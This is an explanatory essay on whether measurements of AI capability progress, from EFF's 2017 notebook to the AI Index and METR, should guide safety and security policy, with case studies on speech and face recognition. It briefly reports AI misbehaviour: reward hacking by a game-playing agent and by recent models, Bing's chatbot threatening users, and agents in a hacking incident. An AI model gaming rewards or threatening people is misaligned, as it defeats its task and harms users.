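# Should measured progress in AI capability guide policy on AI safety and security?

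## The 2017 disagreement about tracking AI progress

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) measure progress by comparing the scores of successive systems on the same benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. They use benchmarks mainly to learn whether a new method beats an old one. By 2017, several groups had begun collecting benchmark results from across the field, and some hoped the results would also help governments decide what to do about AI. People who work on AI policy still disagree about whether such results help, and with which decisions.

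The journalist Tom Simonite reported an early version of this disagreement in WIRED in 2017. Peter Eckersley, then chief computer scientist at the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a civil liberties organisation in the United States, said that data on progress supported treating AI safety and security as a relevant, and perhaps urgent, field of research. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, doubted that the measures would help officials much. "I'm not sure how useful it'll be," he said, in the extract in Stanford CIS's *Do We Need a Speedometer for Artificial Intelligence?*. He argued that decision-makers need a high-level grasp of the technology and a strong sense of values more than detailed measures of progress.

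Eckersley and Calo were talking about slightly different groups of people. Eckersley's remark was about a field of research, which concerns scientists and their funders. Simonite raised Calo's doubt in connection with officials and regulators coping with the effects of smarter software in areas such as privacy. Calo had just published a roadmap of AI policy issues in a law review, where he pointed out that scholars had a framework for dealing with discriminatory computer systems as early as 1996. He also had a low opinion of the more dramatic warnings about AI. That August, The Irish Times (2017) quoted his view that nothing in the literature suggested AI could model the full intelligence of even a lower mammal.

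### The EFF notebook

Eckersley himself worked on measuring AI progress, through the AI Progress Measurement project that EFF launched in June 2017 with support from the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-maker. In its launch post, EFF asked how much of the talk about AI was hype and how much was real progress, and said there was no good single place to look up the best results. EFF was interested mainly in policy. It wanted to know which types of AI it had to start engaging with "on legal, political, and technical safety fronts", and it argued that journalists, policymakers and users must be able to anticipate risks. In *EFF Launches New AI Progress Measurement Project*, an announcement on the technology site Slashdot, Eckersley said the project aimed to improve conversations about the social implications, transparency, safety and security of AI.

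The result was a notebook, a public web document of text, code and charts that anyone could correct or extend. *Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) sorted its contents into three layers. A problem is an important category of task, such as classifying images. A metric is one way of measuring progress on that problem, usually with a particular test dataset. A measurement is the score that one algorithm got on one metric at a particular time. Under image classification, for example, the notebook listed the ImageNet contest and the leading system's error rate by date: 28.2% in 2010, 16.4% in 2012 and 2.25% in July 2017. Eckersley and Nasser asked contributors to focus on results at or near the best of their day. They also marked which tasks most capable humans can do and which only the very best can, though they called human performance "a very arbitrary standard".

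By late August 2017, Eckersley and Nasser had collected 57 problems, 129 metrics and 1,636 measurements. They counted 61 of the metrics, nearly half, as solved, but 46 of those measured performance on video games for the Atari 2600 console. They counted six of the 41 language metrics as solved, including several tests of speech recognition. Of the 57 problems, 34 had no metric.

Coverage was weakest for safety and security. Eckersley and Nasser tagged 11 problems with the word "safety" and two with the word "security", and marked none of them as solved. Only one of these, the detection of pedestrians and other obstacles, had any metrics. It had five, each named after an existing test set, but nobody had yet imported the scores. The remaining entries were mostly questions that nobody had yet turned into a test. One was how to let a system learn by trial and error when a single error would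 be catastrophic. Another was how to prevent reward hacking, in which a system collects points in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Their example was an agent that plays the Atari game Road Runner and may get itself killed repeatedly to stay on level 1, where it can earn more points than on level 2.

They were unsure whether progress on some entries would make AI safer or less safe to deploy. For example, they tagged the detection of security bugs as both "safety" and "unsafe". On privacy, which Simonite had mentioned when he turned to Calo, they wrote that many of the interesting problems would come from choices about how people apply the technology, rather than from a lack of algorithmic progress.

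The notebook contained no scores for how safe AI systems were. It could therefore support safety research only through its record of what the systems could do, together with an argument that growing ability calls for work on safety.

EFF has since archived the notebook, noting that the project was active during 2017 and has had no updates since. Eckersley kept working on the subject, and in February 2018 he co-authored *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin et al., 2018), a report on forecasting and preventing misuse. His homepage lists SafeLife among his later projects. It is a benchmark environment for the safety of systems that learn by trial and error, a kind of test his notebook had lacked.

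### The AI Index

EFF also supplied data to the AI Index, a larger effort that appeared later in 2017. Yoav Shoham, an emeritus professor of computer science at Stanford University, conceived the index, which grew out of the One Hundred Year Study on Artificial Intelligence, a long-term project based at Stanford. Stanford News' *Stanford-led artificial intelligence index tracks emerging field* compared it with gross domestic product and the S&P 500 share index, as a regular measure of a whole sector. Shoham complained that people were "flying blind" in their discussions of AI because they lacked the data to evaluate what was going on.

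The Index, now based at Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HAI), covered more kinds of thing than the notebook did, with at least 18 series in all. HAI's *The 2017 AI Index Report* (2017) explains that some series measured the volume of activity, such as conference attendance and startup investment, while others measured technical performance, such as how well computers understand images or prove theorems. Most of the growth figures that Stanford News publicised at the launch were about activity: 14 times as many active AI startups as in 2000, six times as much venture capital, and a 45-fold rise over 30 years in enrolment on Stanford's introductory machine-learning course. A count of startups is evidence of money and enthusiasm rather than of what any system can do, so anyone who cites the Index to show that AI is progressing has to say which series they mean.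 The editors printed expert comments alongside the charts to add interpretation that the data lacked. Shoham conceded that the first edition was very centred on the United States.

Unlike the notebook, the Index has continued. Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2026*, the ninth edition, came out in April 2026. It has nine chapters and lists policymakers first among its intended readers.

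The AI systems described in the 2026 edition can do much that those of 2017 could not. That year, Eckersley and Nasser called writing computer programs from a plain description "a very unsolved problem", and Shoham said that computers lacked the common sense of a five-year-old. The 2026 edition reports that performance on SWE-bench Verified, a leading coding benchmark, rose in one year from 60% of the human baseline to nearly 100%. It also reports that a version of Google's Gemini model earned a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and that generative AI reached about 53% of the population within three years. On 20 November 2026 METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, reported that the abilities relevant to AI research itself were improving rapidly and becoming harder to measure. The 2017 notebook listed finding security bugs but had no metric for it, and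 METR has since investigated how AI agents behaved in a hacking incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face.

### Terms

Some of this disagreement arises because writers on AI use several of its terms in more than one sense. The table gives one meaning for each.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What an AI system can do when it tries, as distinct from what it tends to do or what effects it has in use | A model that can write a working computer virus has that capability even if it refuses every request for one. |
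| Benchmark | A fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, for comparing AI systems | In the ImageNet contest every system labels the same photographs, and the organisers publish its error rate. |
| Capability trend | The change over time in a measure of what the best AI systems can do | Eckersley and Nasser recorded a rise in the best score on a reading-comprehension test from 80.4 in November 2016 to 84.9 the following August. |
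| Trustworthiness research | Work on making AI systems reliable, safe and secure, and on checking that they are | A team tests whether a medical model's answers stay correct when patients describe their symptoms in unusual words. |
| Safety | Concerns harm from a system's own failures or behaviour | The software in a driverless car fails to detect a cyclist. |
| Security | Concerns attacks on a system, or attacks that somebody makes with it | A thief uses a model to find a way into a bank's network. |
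| Granular measure | A detailed figure about a narrow ability | A speech recogniser gets 6% of the words wrong in one set of recorded telephone calls. |
| High-level grasp | A working understanding of how AI is built, what it does well and badly, and how it fails, without command of technical detail | An official knows that a language model learns from existing text and can state falsehoods fluently, but could not name its score on any test. |

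Capability needs the most care, because readers can easily mistake a benchmark score for a measure of behaviour or consequences. If a system can find flaws in software, people may use it to repair them, or they may not use it at all.

Safety and security overlap in practice. Stanford HAI's *Responsible AI* (2026), a chapter of the latest Index, defines security as protection against cyber threats and misuse, but its example of safety is an industrial control system that engineers test under simulated attacks as well as sensor failures. Eckersley and Nasser used both "safety" and "security" to tag the problem of adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to make a classifier get them wrong.

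### Four decisions

Eckersley and Calo both discussed whether measurements inform policy, but "informing policy" can mean helping with at least four different decisions, and a figure that helps with one may be useless for another. A research funder could take the fall in ImageNet errors as a sign that machine vision was about to spread, but a road-safety regulator could not use it to determine whether one company's car would stop for a pedestrian at dusk.

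1. What research to fund. A government or a foundation has a limited budget and must divide it between fields. Notes by Open Philanthropy (2016) record such a choice at an early stage: in May 2016 its staff interviewed Eckersley and an EFF colleague about the computer security of AI, among other topics, while they considered how to support work on the long-term outcomes of AI. Eckersley's claim in WIRED is about this decision.

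2. When to prepare. An agency needs time to hire specialists, rehearse for an emergency or replace vulnerable software, so it may have to start before the systems that worry it exist. It needs some idea of how long it has, and of what a wrong guess would cost in either direction. EFF's wish to see risks coming belongs here.

3. Where to set a legal trigger. A legislature can write duties that begin at a stated level, for instance a rule that any developer whose model passes a certain score must let outsiders test it. The number then determines who has the duty and who escapes it, and developers have a reason to dispute the measurement or to stay just below the line.

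4. What to require of a particular product. A regulator has a specific system in front of it, such as a tool that scores applicants for loans, and must say whether a company may use it, for what purpose and with which safeguards. Much of a privacy regulator's work is of this kind. Calo's doubt seems to bear on it most directly, although he spoke of decision-makers in general.

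## The argument from measured progress to safety and security research

Eckersley told WIRED that data on progress supported research on safety and security, but he did not explain the connection. He and his EFF colleagues Gillula and Williams gave more of the reasoning in *Comments of Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2017), written evidence submitted that September to a committee of the British House of Lords. They wrote that their data showed rapid advances on a very wide range of problems, and that talent, money and computing power would probably keep the trend going. They stressed that the pace over the next 5 to 20 years was highly uncertain, but saw some possibility of drastically transformative AI within 10 to 30 years. If it came, they wrote, the risks from insecure computers would almost certainly rise dramatically. They concluded that governments should already be spending more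 on secure computing infrastructure and defensive cybersecurity.

They used the trend only for this purpose. They thought most aspects of AI were too speculative and immature to regulate. They did favour considering regulation of biased systems that help institutions make decisions about people, but for this they cited documented harm from systems already in use, many of them simple statistical models.

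### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. The abilities of AI systems are growing fast and will go on growing for some years.
2. People will use more able systems in places where a failure or an attack costs more.
3. Safeguards do not improve at the same rate by themselves.
4. Research that produces better safeguards takes years.
5. So researchers should start on it early, before the more able systems arrive.

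A capability trend is direct evidence only of how abilities have grown so far. To extend the trend, a forecaster must assume that whatever drove the growth will continue, which is why Eckersley and his colleagues mentioned talent, money and computing power.

Spending, sales and user surveys provide the evidence on whether people will use AI systems where failure would do serious damage. A hospital may decline to buy a very capable diagnostic system for years. The trend in capability bears more directly on security, because attackers can use a tool without waiting for anyone's approval. A model that finds flaws in software endangers a bank as soon as one thief has it, even if the bank uses no AI.

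The claim about safeguards needs measurements of safeguards over time, and the 2017 notebook had none. Some safeguards improve as a by-product of general ability. A better vision system, for example, misses fewer pedestrians. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) cites a systematic study of harmlessness benchmarks, which found that many of them mostly reflected a model's general capabilities. This might mean that safety rises with ability, or equally that the benchmarks do not measure safety, in which case rising scores would not be evidence for or against the premise. More than 30 countries back the International AI Safety Report, a regular review of the evidence by a large group of experts. According to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Fattahi, 2026), a briefing on the latest edition, the reviewers warned that safeguards were not keeping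 pace with capabilities.

To judge how long research takes, one has to look at the history of particular problems. Eckersley and Nasser listed reward hacking as an open problem in 2017. In 2025, Bommasani, Singer and colleagues noted in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that recent models from many companies still showed it. The case fits the premise that such research is slow, but it is weaker evidence that more money in 2017 would have sped it up.

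### When a measurement is worth having

Decision theory, the study of how to choose well under uncertainty, has a test for whether a measurement is any use to the person who must decide. The measurement has value only if at least one of its possible results would change the choice. Suppose that a funder can take one of several actions, *a*, and that the outcome depends on some fact about the world, *s*, which the funder does not know. Let *U(a, s)* stand for how good the outcome is, and *x* for the result of the measurement. The value of the measurement is then

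V = Eₓ[ maxₐ E( U(a, s) | x ) ] − maxₐ E( U(a, s) )

where E means an average weighted by probability. The term after the minus sign describes a funder who decides without measuring: she averages each action over everything that might be true and takes the best. The term before it describes a funder who sees the result first, revises her probabilities and then takes the best action, with the outcome averaged over all the results she might have seen. V cannot be negative, because she is always free to ignore the result. If the same action comes out best whatever the result, the two terms are equal and V is zero. Where V is positive, the measurement is still worth buying only if it costs less than V.

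This standard is stricter than the one AI policy researchers usually apply. *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (Whittlestone and Clark, 2021), for example, defines measurement as gathering information that reduces expected uncertainty about something. Measurement could meet that definition by making a government far less uncertain about the speed of progress, without changing what the government does.

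### A worked example: 24 months of research

METR measures AI progress by time horizon, the length of task that a system can complete with a given probability, usually 50%. Task length is the time skilled humans take to do the task. METR (2026) reports that in its original data, the time horizon of the leading systems doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025, though the trend is somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. If the horizon doubles every D months, it grows by a factor of 2^(t/D) over t months.

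Over a 24-month research project, the horizon would grow about 11-fold if it doubled every seven months, and about 100-fold if it doubled every 3.6 months. A system that could manage one day's work at the start would manage about two working weeks by the end in the slower case, and about 20 in the faster one.

Whether the difference matters depends on what the funder is worried about. Suppose the worry is that AI systems will be able to finish a task that takes a skilled person a working month, or 20 days. Starting from one day, that is about 4.3 doublings away, which would take 30 months at the slower pace and under 16 months at the faster. The 24-month project would deliver its safeguard six months early at the slower pace and more than eight months late at the faster. The funder could instead pay for a stopgap, such as extra human checks on what a system does, which would be ready in six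 months but would work less well and stop being useful sooner. The table lists an invented score for how much good each choice does.

| Choice | Doubling time of 7 months | Doubling time of 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| Start the long-term project now | 10 | 2 |
| Start the stopgap now | 4 | 6 |
| Wait a year, then start the long-term project | 3 | 1 |

If the funder thinks the two speeds equally likely, the long-term project scores 6 on average and the stopgap 5, so without a measurement she picks the long-term project. If a measurement established the speed, she could pick the long-term project in the slow case and the stopgap in the fast one, for an average of (10 + 6)/2 = 8, which is 2 more than without the measurement.

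The same measurement would not help a funder who cannot pay for a stopgap and only has to decide whether to begin the long-term project now or in a year. Beginning now scores higher in both columns, because a project begun a year late would finish in month 36 and miss the deadline at either speed.

The argument does not hold if progress is slow enough. Once the doubling time passes about 8.3 months, even the delayed project finishes in time, and at 12 months the funder has more than four years before the systems she worries about arrive. She might then gain by waiting, because researchers would know better what those systems look like. Many of the safety problems in the 2017 notebook concerned agents that learn by trial and error, often in simple games, whereas the models that later came into wide use worked mainly with language. Reward hacking turned out to affect both, but a funder could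 not have counted on that. Research projects often overrun, which is a reason to start sooner than the arithmetic requires. But AI may also shorten the research, in which case 24 months would be too long an estimate.

The example also indicates how precise the measurement has to be. The funder's choice between the two kinds of research depends on whether the doubling time is above or below about five and a half months, so evidence that moved the estimate from 7 months to 6.5 would not change her choice.

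### How neglected the research is

A case for more funding also needs the premise that too few people are already doing the work. In 2017 Eckersley and his colleagues could fairly describe the field as emerging and its questions as far from solved, but the field has grown a good deal since.

The most recent count, *Whose Safety?* (Silva and Oduro, 2026), used a language model to classify 69,290 papers from ten leading AI conferences based on their titles and abstracts. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%. The share grew from 1.5% to 4.0% between 2023 and 2024 alone. Silva and Oduro counted only work to align, interpret or secure highly capable systems. The figure leaves out some trustworthiness research because they put the reliability of narrower systems in a separate class.

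Other counts give quite different shares, so people can find a figure to support the claim that the field is tiny or the claim that it is thriving. *Still a drop in the bucket*, from the Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), which tracks research worldwide, used a very broad definition of safety and still found that it made up only about 2% of all AI research. That report covers 2018 to 2023, so it misses the recent surge, and it divides by the whole AI literature rather than by the papers at a few selective conferences. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) looked only at papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025. It classed 438 of 3,140 academic papers (about 14%) and 255 of 1,272 company papers (about 20%) as work on safety and reliability.

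Funders cannot tell from these shares how much safety research would be enough. They would learn more from the topics the papers cover. Silva and Oduro found that interpretability (working out what goes on inside a model), red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and alignment training made up 72% of safety papers. Only 28 of 2,182 papers dealt with tests for dangerous capabilities, scheming and deception, biological risk, or ways of controlling a model that its developers do not trust. Companies and government institutes publish some of this work outside the conferences, so 28 is an undercount, but the imbalance is large.

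Silva and Oduro were concerned with a different gap. Only 11% of the safety papers mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of AI ethics papers, and none of the safety papers names Black communities. They argue that the field treats harms to some people as catastrophes and harms to others as mere bias. Their data also bear on the premise about serious failures, since fewer than 1% of safety papers draw on evidence from systems in use.

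The premise that safety research is neglected is therefore weaker overall than it was in 2017, but it is still plausible for particular topics. These counts don't show whether the work EFF recommended funding is neglected, because they cover AI research, which excludes most work to secure ordinary computers.

### The case for government monitoring

Whittlestone, then at the University of Cambridge, and Clark, of the AI developer Anthropic, wanted governments to measure AI progress themselves. Clark had already compiled a collection of progress measurements with Miles Brundage, which Eckersley and Nasser drew on for their notebook. Whittlestone and Clark argued that facial recognition and deepfakes had surprised governments even though researchers had been developing the underlying technologies for well over a decade. They argued that officials could have followed that research and considered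 its implications before companies began selling the products. Governments already used inflation figures to manage the economy and traffic counts to plan roads, but they learned about AI mainly through occasional meetings with experts, which Whittlestone and Clark considered too slow.

Whittlestone and Clark proposed that governments monitor both the systems already in use and the new abilities emerging from research, repeating measurements over time to detect changes. Their main example for systems in use was facial recognition. In 2018 a project called Gender Shades found that commercial systems performed unevenly across genders and skin types, and IBM updated its product in response. The following year the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US government agency, tested more than a hundred systems and found significant disparities. Whittlestone and Clark wanted a continuous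 stream of such results instead of occasional audits. Such results help a regulator assess a particular product, whether or not they show a trend.

Their example for emerging abilities passes the test from decision theory because a possible finding could change a decision. If governments discovered that offensive uses of AI in computer security were developing much faster than defensive ones, they might act to improve the balance. Other proposed measures, such as a country's share of AI research, would have value under the formula only if they were tied to a similar decision.

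Whittlestone and Clark thought that governments should keep the core of this work in-house, even if they hired outsiders for parts of it. Officials would then get answers to their own questions, and the public sector would gain people able to analyse the technology. Whittlestone and Clark predicted that if governments did nothing, companies would exploit the lack of information, lawmakers would react hastily to each surprise, and private interests would pay for measurement schemes that served commercial ends. Several governments have since built some of this capacity. Casper and colleagues found that by February 2025, Canada, the European Union, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States all had an institute for AI governance.

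Whittlestone and Clark said governments should analyse what was commercially available and not seek privileged access to companies' internal work. A government that kept to this limit would see nothing of a model its developer used only in-house, which matters more for early warning than for checking products. Casper and colleagues would go further and have developers register their most advanced systems whether or not they intend to release them.

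### How much evidence governments need before they act

Few people object to governments learning more about AI, but they disagree more sharply about what governments may do in the meantime. In 2024, California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill aimed largely at future risks from advanced models, and said that the state's approach had to rest on empirical evidence and science. In the same year, Rishi Bommasani of Stanford and 16 co-authors published an article calling for science- and evidence-based AI policy. They argued that the risks used to justify "highly committal policy" should meet a high evidentiary standard. They also called for research on marginal risk, meaning the risk that AI adds to what existing technology already poses, and for a plan setting out which policies would suit which conditions. Bommasani and colleagues made the case again in the journal Science in 2025.

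Bommasani (2025) also argues, in *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy*, that evidence needs to lead to agreement among scientists. He suggests that NeurIPS, the largest academic AI conference, learn from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, whose authors debate the evidence at length and report where they still disagree. He concedes that evidence and consensus often come slowly, but he would still rather pursue them hard than have governments make important policy without consulting scientists.

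Casper and colleagues reply that the existing evidence is a biased sample. Companies choose what to disclose. After Microsoft's Bing chatbot threatened users in 2023, for example, the company never published a report on what went wrong. Researchers study what they can measure easily, and effects on society are hard to reproduce in a laboratory. A good safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle Challenger completed nine missions before the one that destroyed it. Casper and colleagues add that tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research.

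They also object that five of the 2024 article's 17 authors had company ties that the article did not list. The authors later added a note saying that several of them had unlisted affiliations, but did not name the affiliations. That is a good reason to read the article warily, but it does not show that high standards of evidence are a mistake.

The most useful part of their reply distinguishes two kinds of regulation. Substantive regulation limits what developers may do with their systems, like a ban on a food ingredient. Process regulation governs how they go about it, like a requirement to print nutrition facts. Casper and colleagues accept that thin evidence can justify postponing a substantive rule. But they think it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess risks and report incidents would produce the missing evidence. If a process rule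 is applied to a company unnecessarily, the result is some extra paperwork.

The two sides are closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Casper and colleagues themselves say that the 2024 article also called for a registry, incident reporting and monitoring, but they object that it gave regulators no definite role in any of these. The two sides still disagree mainly about whether governments should compel companies to supply the evidence, and how soon.

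After his veto, Newsom asked three senior academics and policy experts for a report on how California should govern AI, and Bommasani became one of its two lead writers. In that report, published in June 2025, Bommasani and colleagues count as evidence both observed harm and prediction from historical cases, modelling, simulations and adversarial testing. They point out that people can reliably predict that a nuclear weapon would cause extensive harm without watching one explode.

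On this view a capability trend can count as evidence for policy, and the report uses one, quoting OpenAI's statement from April 2025 that its models were on the cusp of being able to help novices create known biological threats, and that the company expected "current trends of rapidly increasing capability to continue". The comparison with a nuclear weapon makes this sort of forecast look more reliable than it is. Physicists can calculate the effect of a bomb from a well-tested theory, but no comparable theory links rising test scores to attacks. Bommasani and colleagues warn that standard measures such as multiple-choice exams may be poor proxies for what a model can do in real use, and they report that experts disagree about whether capabilities will advance slowly or extremely rapidly.

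The argument starts from the "evidence dilemma" described in the 2025 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Measures that governments adopt early, on limited evidence, may prove ineffective or unnecessary. If governments wait for stronger evidence, a sudden leap in capabilities could leave society unprepared or unable to reduce the risk.

The dilemma is harder for some decisions than for others. Let C be the cost of acting now, L the loss that early action would prevent, and p the probability that the loss would otherwise occur. Acting early is worthwhile on average if p is greater than C/L. If the possible loss is £2 billion, the threshold for a £20 million research programme is only 1%, or 2% if the research has an even chance of producing a safeguard that works. For a ban that cost the economy £500 million, the threshold would be 25%, even if the ban were certain to work. A government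 can therefore reasonably pay for research, or require companies to report incidents, on much weaker evidence than it would need for a ban.

Some critics deny that anyone can estimate p. Casper and colleagues quote the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, who argue in their 2024 book *AI Snake Oil* that estimates of the probability of a disaster from human-level AI are not meaningful, because there are no past data to calibrate them. The objection is strongest against expensive measures. If L can be as large as human extinction, even a tiny, made-up p would justify almost any ban. A research grant is easier to defend, because it costs little and its supporters can usually point to more ordinary losses, such as a break-in at a hospital's computers, for which past data exist.

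## Objections in principle to steering policy by progress measures

A rough capability trend may be enough for a funder deciding whether to start a research programme. Calo doubted that detailed measures of progress would be much help to officials, who have other decisions to make. Someone who calls such measures "too granular" for policy may be making any of three complaints.

One objection is that the measured task is too narrow. A speech recogniser's score on one set of telephone calls is weak evidence of how it will perform in a courtroom, and the remedy is to test it on more kinds of speech. Another objection is that the figure is more precise than the decision needs. Nobody would draft a wiretap law differently if the error rate were 5.1% rather than 5.9%, so a rounder number would do. The third is that the decision depends on what people value, in which case neither a broader test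 nor a rounder number will settle it.

Driverless cars illustrate the complaint about values. Calo (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, discussed the argument, made by members of Congress and others, that the country should embrace such cars once they drove more safely than people. He thought "safer than humans" an inadequate standard. It left unclear whether the car had to be safer than a human driving unaided or than one with the latest safety features, and whether it had to be safer overall or in all driving conditions. It also didn't specify how much safer the car had to be before the public tolerated or encouraged it. Calo called these questions "not of technology but of policy".

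Suppose human drivers in a city kill 60 vehicle occupants and 40 pedestrians a year, and a fleet of driverless cars would kill 20 occupants and 50 pedestrians. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 70, but pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars, would be in more danger than before. Better crash statistics could not settle whether the city council should accept that trade, but the council would need separate figures for the two groups to see that it faced one.

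Measurement matters again after the council chooses, because somebody must check that the cars meet the standard. Calo left open whether governments, independent certifiers or manufacturers should do the testing, and how they should do it.

People who disagree about values can each find figures to support their position, and both sets of figures may be accurate. Ray Perrault, one of the creators of the AI Index, told Stanford HAI that people who want more government funding may present some numbers to show under-investment, while others present different numbers to show that funding is already heavy.

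### Speech recognition and the privacy regulator

In 2016 Microsoft researchers announced that their system recognised conversational speech as well as people do. They tested it on Switchboard, a set of recorded telephone calls in which strangers discuss an assigned topic. The usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of words a transcriber gets wrong, leaves out or adds, divided by the number of words in a reference transcript. *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition* (Xiong, Droppo and colleagues, 2016) reported a rate of 5.8% for the system and 5.9% for professional transcribers.

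IBM disputed Microsoft's estimate of the human error rate. Microsoft had sent the recordings to its usual transcription contractor, which did not know about the experiment. *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017) used three experienced transcribers, who listened to the audio three or four times, and a fourth who checked their work. The best transcript had an error rate of 5.1% on Switchboard. On CallHome, which consists of calls between friends and relatives, the best human rate was 6.8%, whereas Microsoft had reported 11.3% for people and 11.0% for its machine. Saon and colleagues thought human parity was attainable on Switchboard but "a distant dream" on CallHome. They also noted that 36 of the 40 speakers in the Switchboard test appeared in the training data.

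By August 2017 Microsoft had cut its own error rate to 5.1%, or about one word in 20. In *The Microsoft 2017 Conversational Speech Recognition System*, Xiong, Wu and colleagues (2017) now accepted that human performance "falls within a range depending on the level of effort expended".

The reference transcripts had errors too. Faria, Janin and colleagues (2022), in *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark*, had a linguist correct them and changed some of the scoring rules. Most of the corrections concerned contractions such as "I'm", which a script had always expanded into two words, whatever the speaker had said. With the corrected transcripts and new rules, the error rate of IBM's system, which held the record by then, fell from 4.3% to 2.3%. That drop of two percentage points is 20 times the margin by which Microsoft's system had beaten the human transcribers in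 2016.

The only useful thing a privacy regulator could have learned from the dispute in 2017 was that machines could transcribe some telephone calls about as well as a competent professional. The price of transcription would have mattered more to her than the last percentage point of accuracy. In 2022 Faria and colleagues found that Microsoft's commercial service got 4.5% of the words wrong and cost 3.3 cents per minute of conversation. A human service with a similar error rate, 4.8%, charged $1.25 a minute, about 38 times as much. At the lower price, a company or a police force could consider transcribing every call it had access to.

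This is close to the danger Calo had in mind. His questions about privacy assumed that AI was "performing its assigned tasks only too well". On that view, regulators should worry more as the error rate falls, but they need to know only roughly how far it has fallen.

European regulators who investigated speech systems focused on who was listening. In 2019 somebody leaked recordings from Google's voice assistant to a Belgian broadcaster, including conversations about users' love lives. The Local's *Germany orders Google to stop listening in on audio recordings* (2019) reports that Hamburg's data protection commissioner then began a procedure to stop Google's reviewers from listening for three months, the longest period that EU privacy law allowed. Google suspended the practice across the EU before he could order it to. Apple suspended a similar programme and Amazon let users opt out, according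 to Drozdiak and Turner's *Apple, Google, and Amazon May Have Violated Your Privacy* (2019). Fortune (2019) later reported that the Hamburg authority was also investigating Facebook, where people had reviewed recordings to improve the transcription of voice messages. Error rates therefore had some bearing on privacy, because companies were letting staff hear private conversations to reduce errors.

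The European Data Protection Board later wrote rules for these products in its *Guidelines 02/2021 on virtual voice assistants* (2021). A summary of the draft on the legal website Lexgo covers consent and the prompt deletion of recordings, including those a device makes after activating by accident. Regulators could compare products and demand improvements if they knew how often each device starts recording when nobody has spoken to it, but the word error rate would not help them here.

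### Face recognition and the average

In face recognition, finer measurement exposed a fault that an average would have hidden. A system's average error rate is the error rate for each group of people, weighted by that group's share of the test photographs. Suppose that 90% of the photographs show people from group A, on whom the system errs 1% of the time, and 10% show people from group B, on whom it errs 20% of the time. The average is

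0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20% = 2.9%

A system that errs 3% of the time for everyone would rank below this one, so a buyer who saw only the averages would choose the system that fails one in five people in group B.

The 2018 Gender Shades project looked at the groups separately, and IBM changed its product as a result. According to Whittlestone and Clark, the project built on a dataset and a method that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) had developed, so an academic audit depended partly on public investment in measurement. NIST ran its own, much larger tests in 2019 and published about 1,200 pages of technical analysis that identified specific problems in individual systems.

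Whittlestone and Clark expected that regular testing of this kind would push companies to reduce such disparities to avoid bad publicity or new rules. IBM's response supports this expectation. But the disparities that NIST still found a year later suggest that the publicity around one audit had not been enough to fix the problem across the industry.

Speech recognition has a similar fault. *Decoding disparities* (Zolnoori, Vergez and colleagues, 2024) compared how well automatic systems transcribed Black and White patients talking with nurses in home healthcare. One Amazon service had a median word error rate of 50% for Black patients and 33% for White patients, according to the review *Automatic Speech Recognition in Healthcare in the Post-LLM Era*. A care provider could not have predicted either figure from the record scores on the Switchboard benchmark.

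Equal error rates would not settle whether the police should use face recognition on people in the street. Calo feared that if governments could identify everyone in public, citizens would have little choice but to give up private information. A system that worked equally well on every face would make such identification easier.

### How much detail each decision needs

The right level of detail depends on which of the four decisions somebody has to make. The table gives examples, mostly from speech recognition.

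| Decision | Detail that could change it | Detail that probably could not |
|---|---|---|
| What research to fund | Whether systems are improving quickly, and for whom they work badly | Whether the best error rate is 5.1% or 5.9% |
| When to prepare | Roughly when transcribing every call will become affordable | Which company holds the record |
| Where to set a legal trigger | The exact test, reference answers and scoring rules | A general impression that systems are improving |
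| What to require of a particular product | Its error rate for each group of users, in the conditions where they will use it | The score of the best research system |

A legal trigger needs the most precision. Suppose a law imposed duties on the developer of any speech system with an error rate below 4%. IBM's system would be exempt at its published rate of 4.3% but covered at the corrected rate of 2.3%, even though its output was the same.

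A regulator deciding about one company's product needs to know how that product performs, and for whom, which is more detail than the progress trackers collected. A record of the best results, like Eckersley and Nasser's, is better suited to forecasting. Calo's doubt is therefore well founded if it concerns records of the best scores, but much weaker if it concerns detailed measurement in general.

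Eckersley replied that measures of progress would become more useful over time. One reason to expect this, which EFF gave when it launched the notebook, was that machine learning was becoming part of everyday life, where bad design or use could violate privacy, threaten safety and perpetuate injustice. EFF did not want people to be "playing catch-up with the technology".

More decisions do now depend on what AI can do, but individual tests become less useful as systems improve. Switchboard worked well for telling strong systems from weak ones while error rates were well above 10%. By 2022, correcting the reference transcripts alone removed more than a third of the errors counted against IBM's system. Eckersley's prediction holds only if somebody keeps replacing the tests.

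### Capability and adoption

Even a perfect measure of capability might be the wrong guide to policy. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, call advanced AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they argue that how fast people and organisations change will limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than progress in capabilities will.

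Kapoor and colleagues take medicine as an example. AI may well speed up drug discovery, but clinical trials take years because of regulations and safety risks. They want researchers to ask next whether testing could be made faster. A health minister who wanted faster testing would learn more from a study of trials than from a chart of AI progress.

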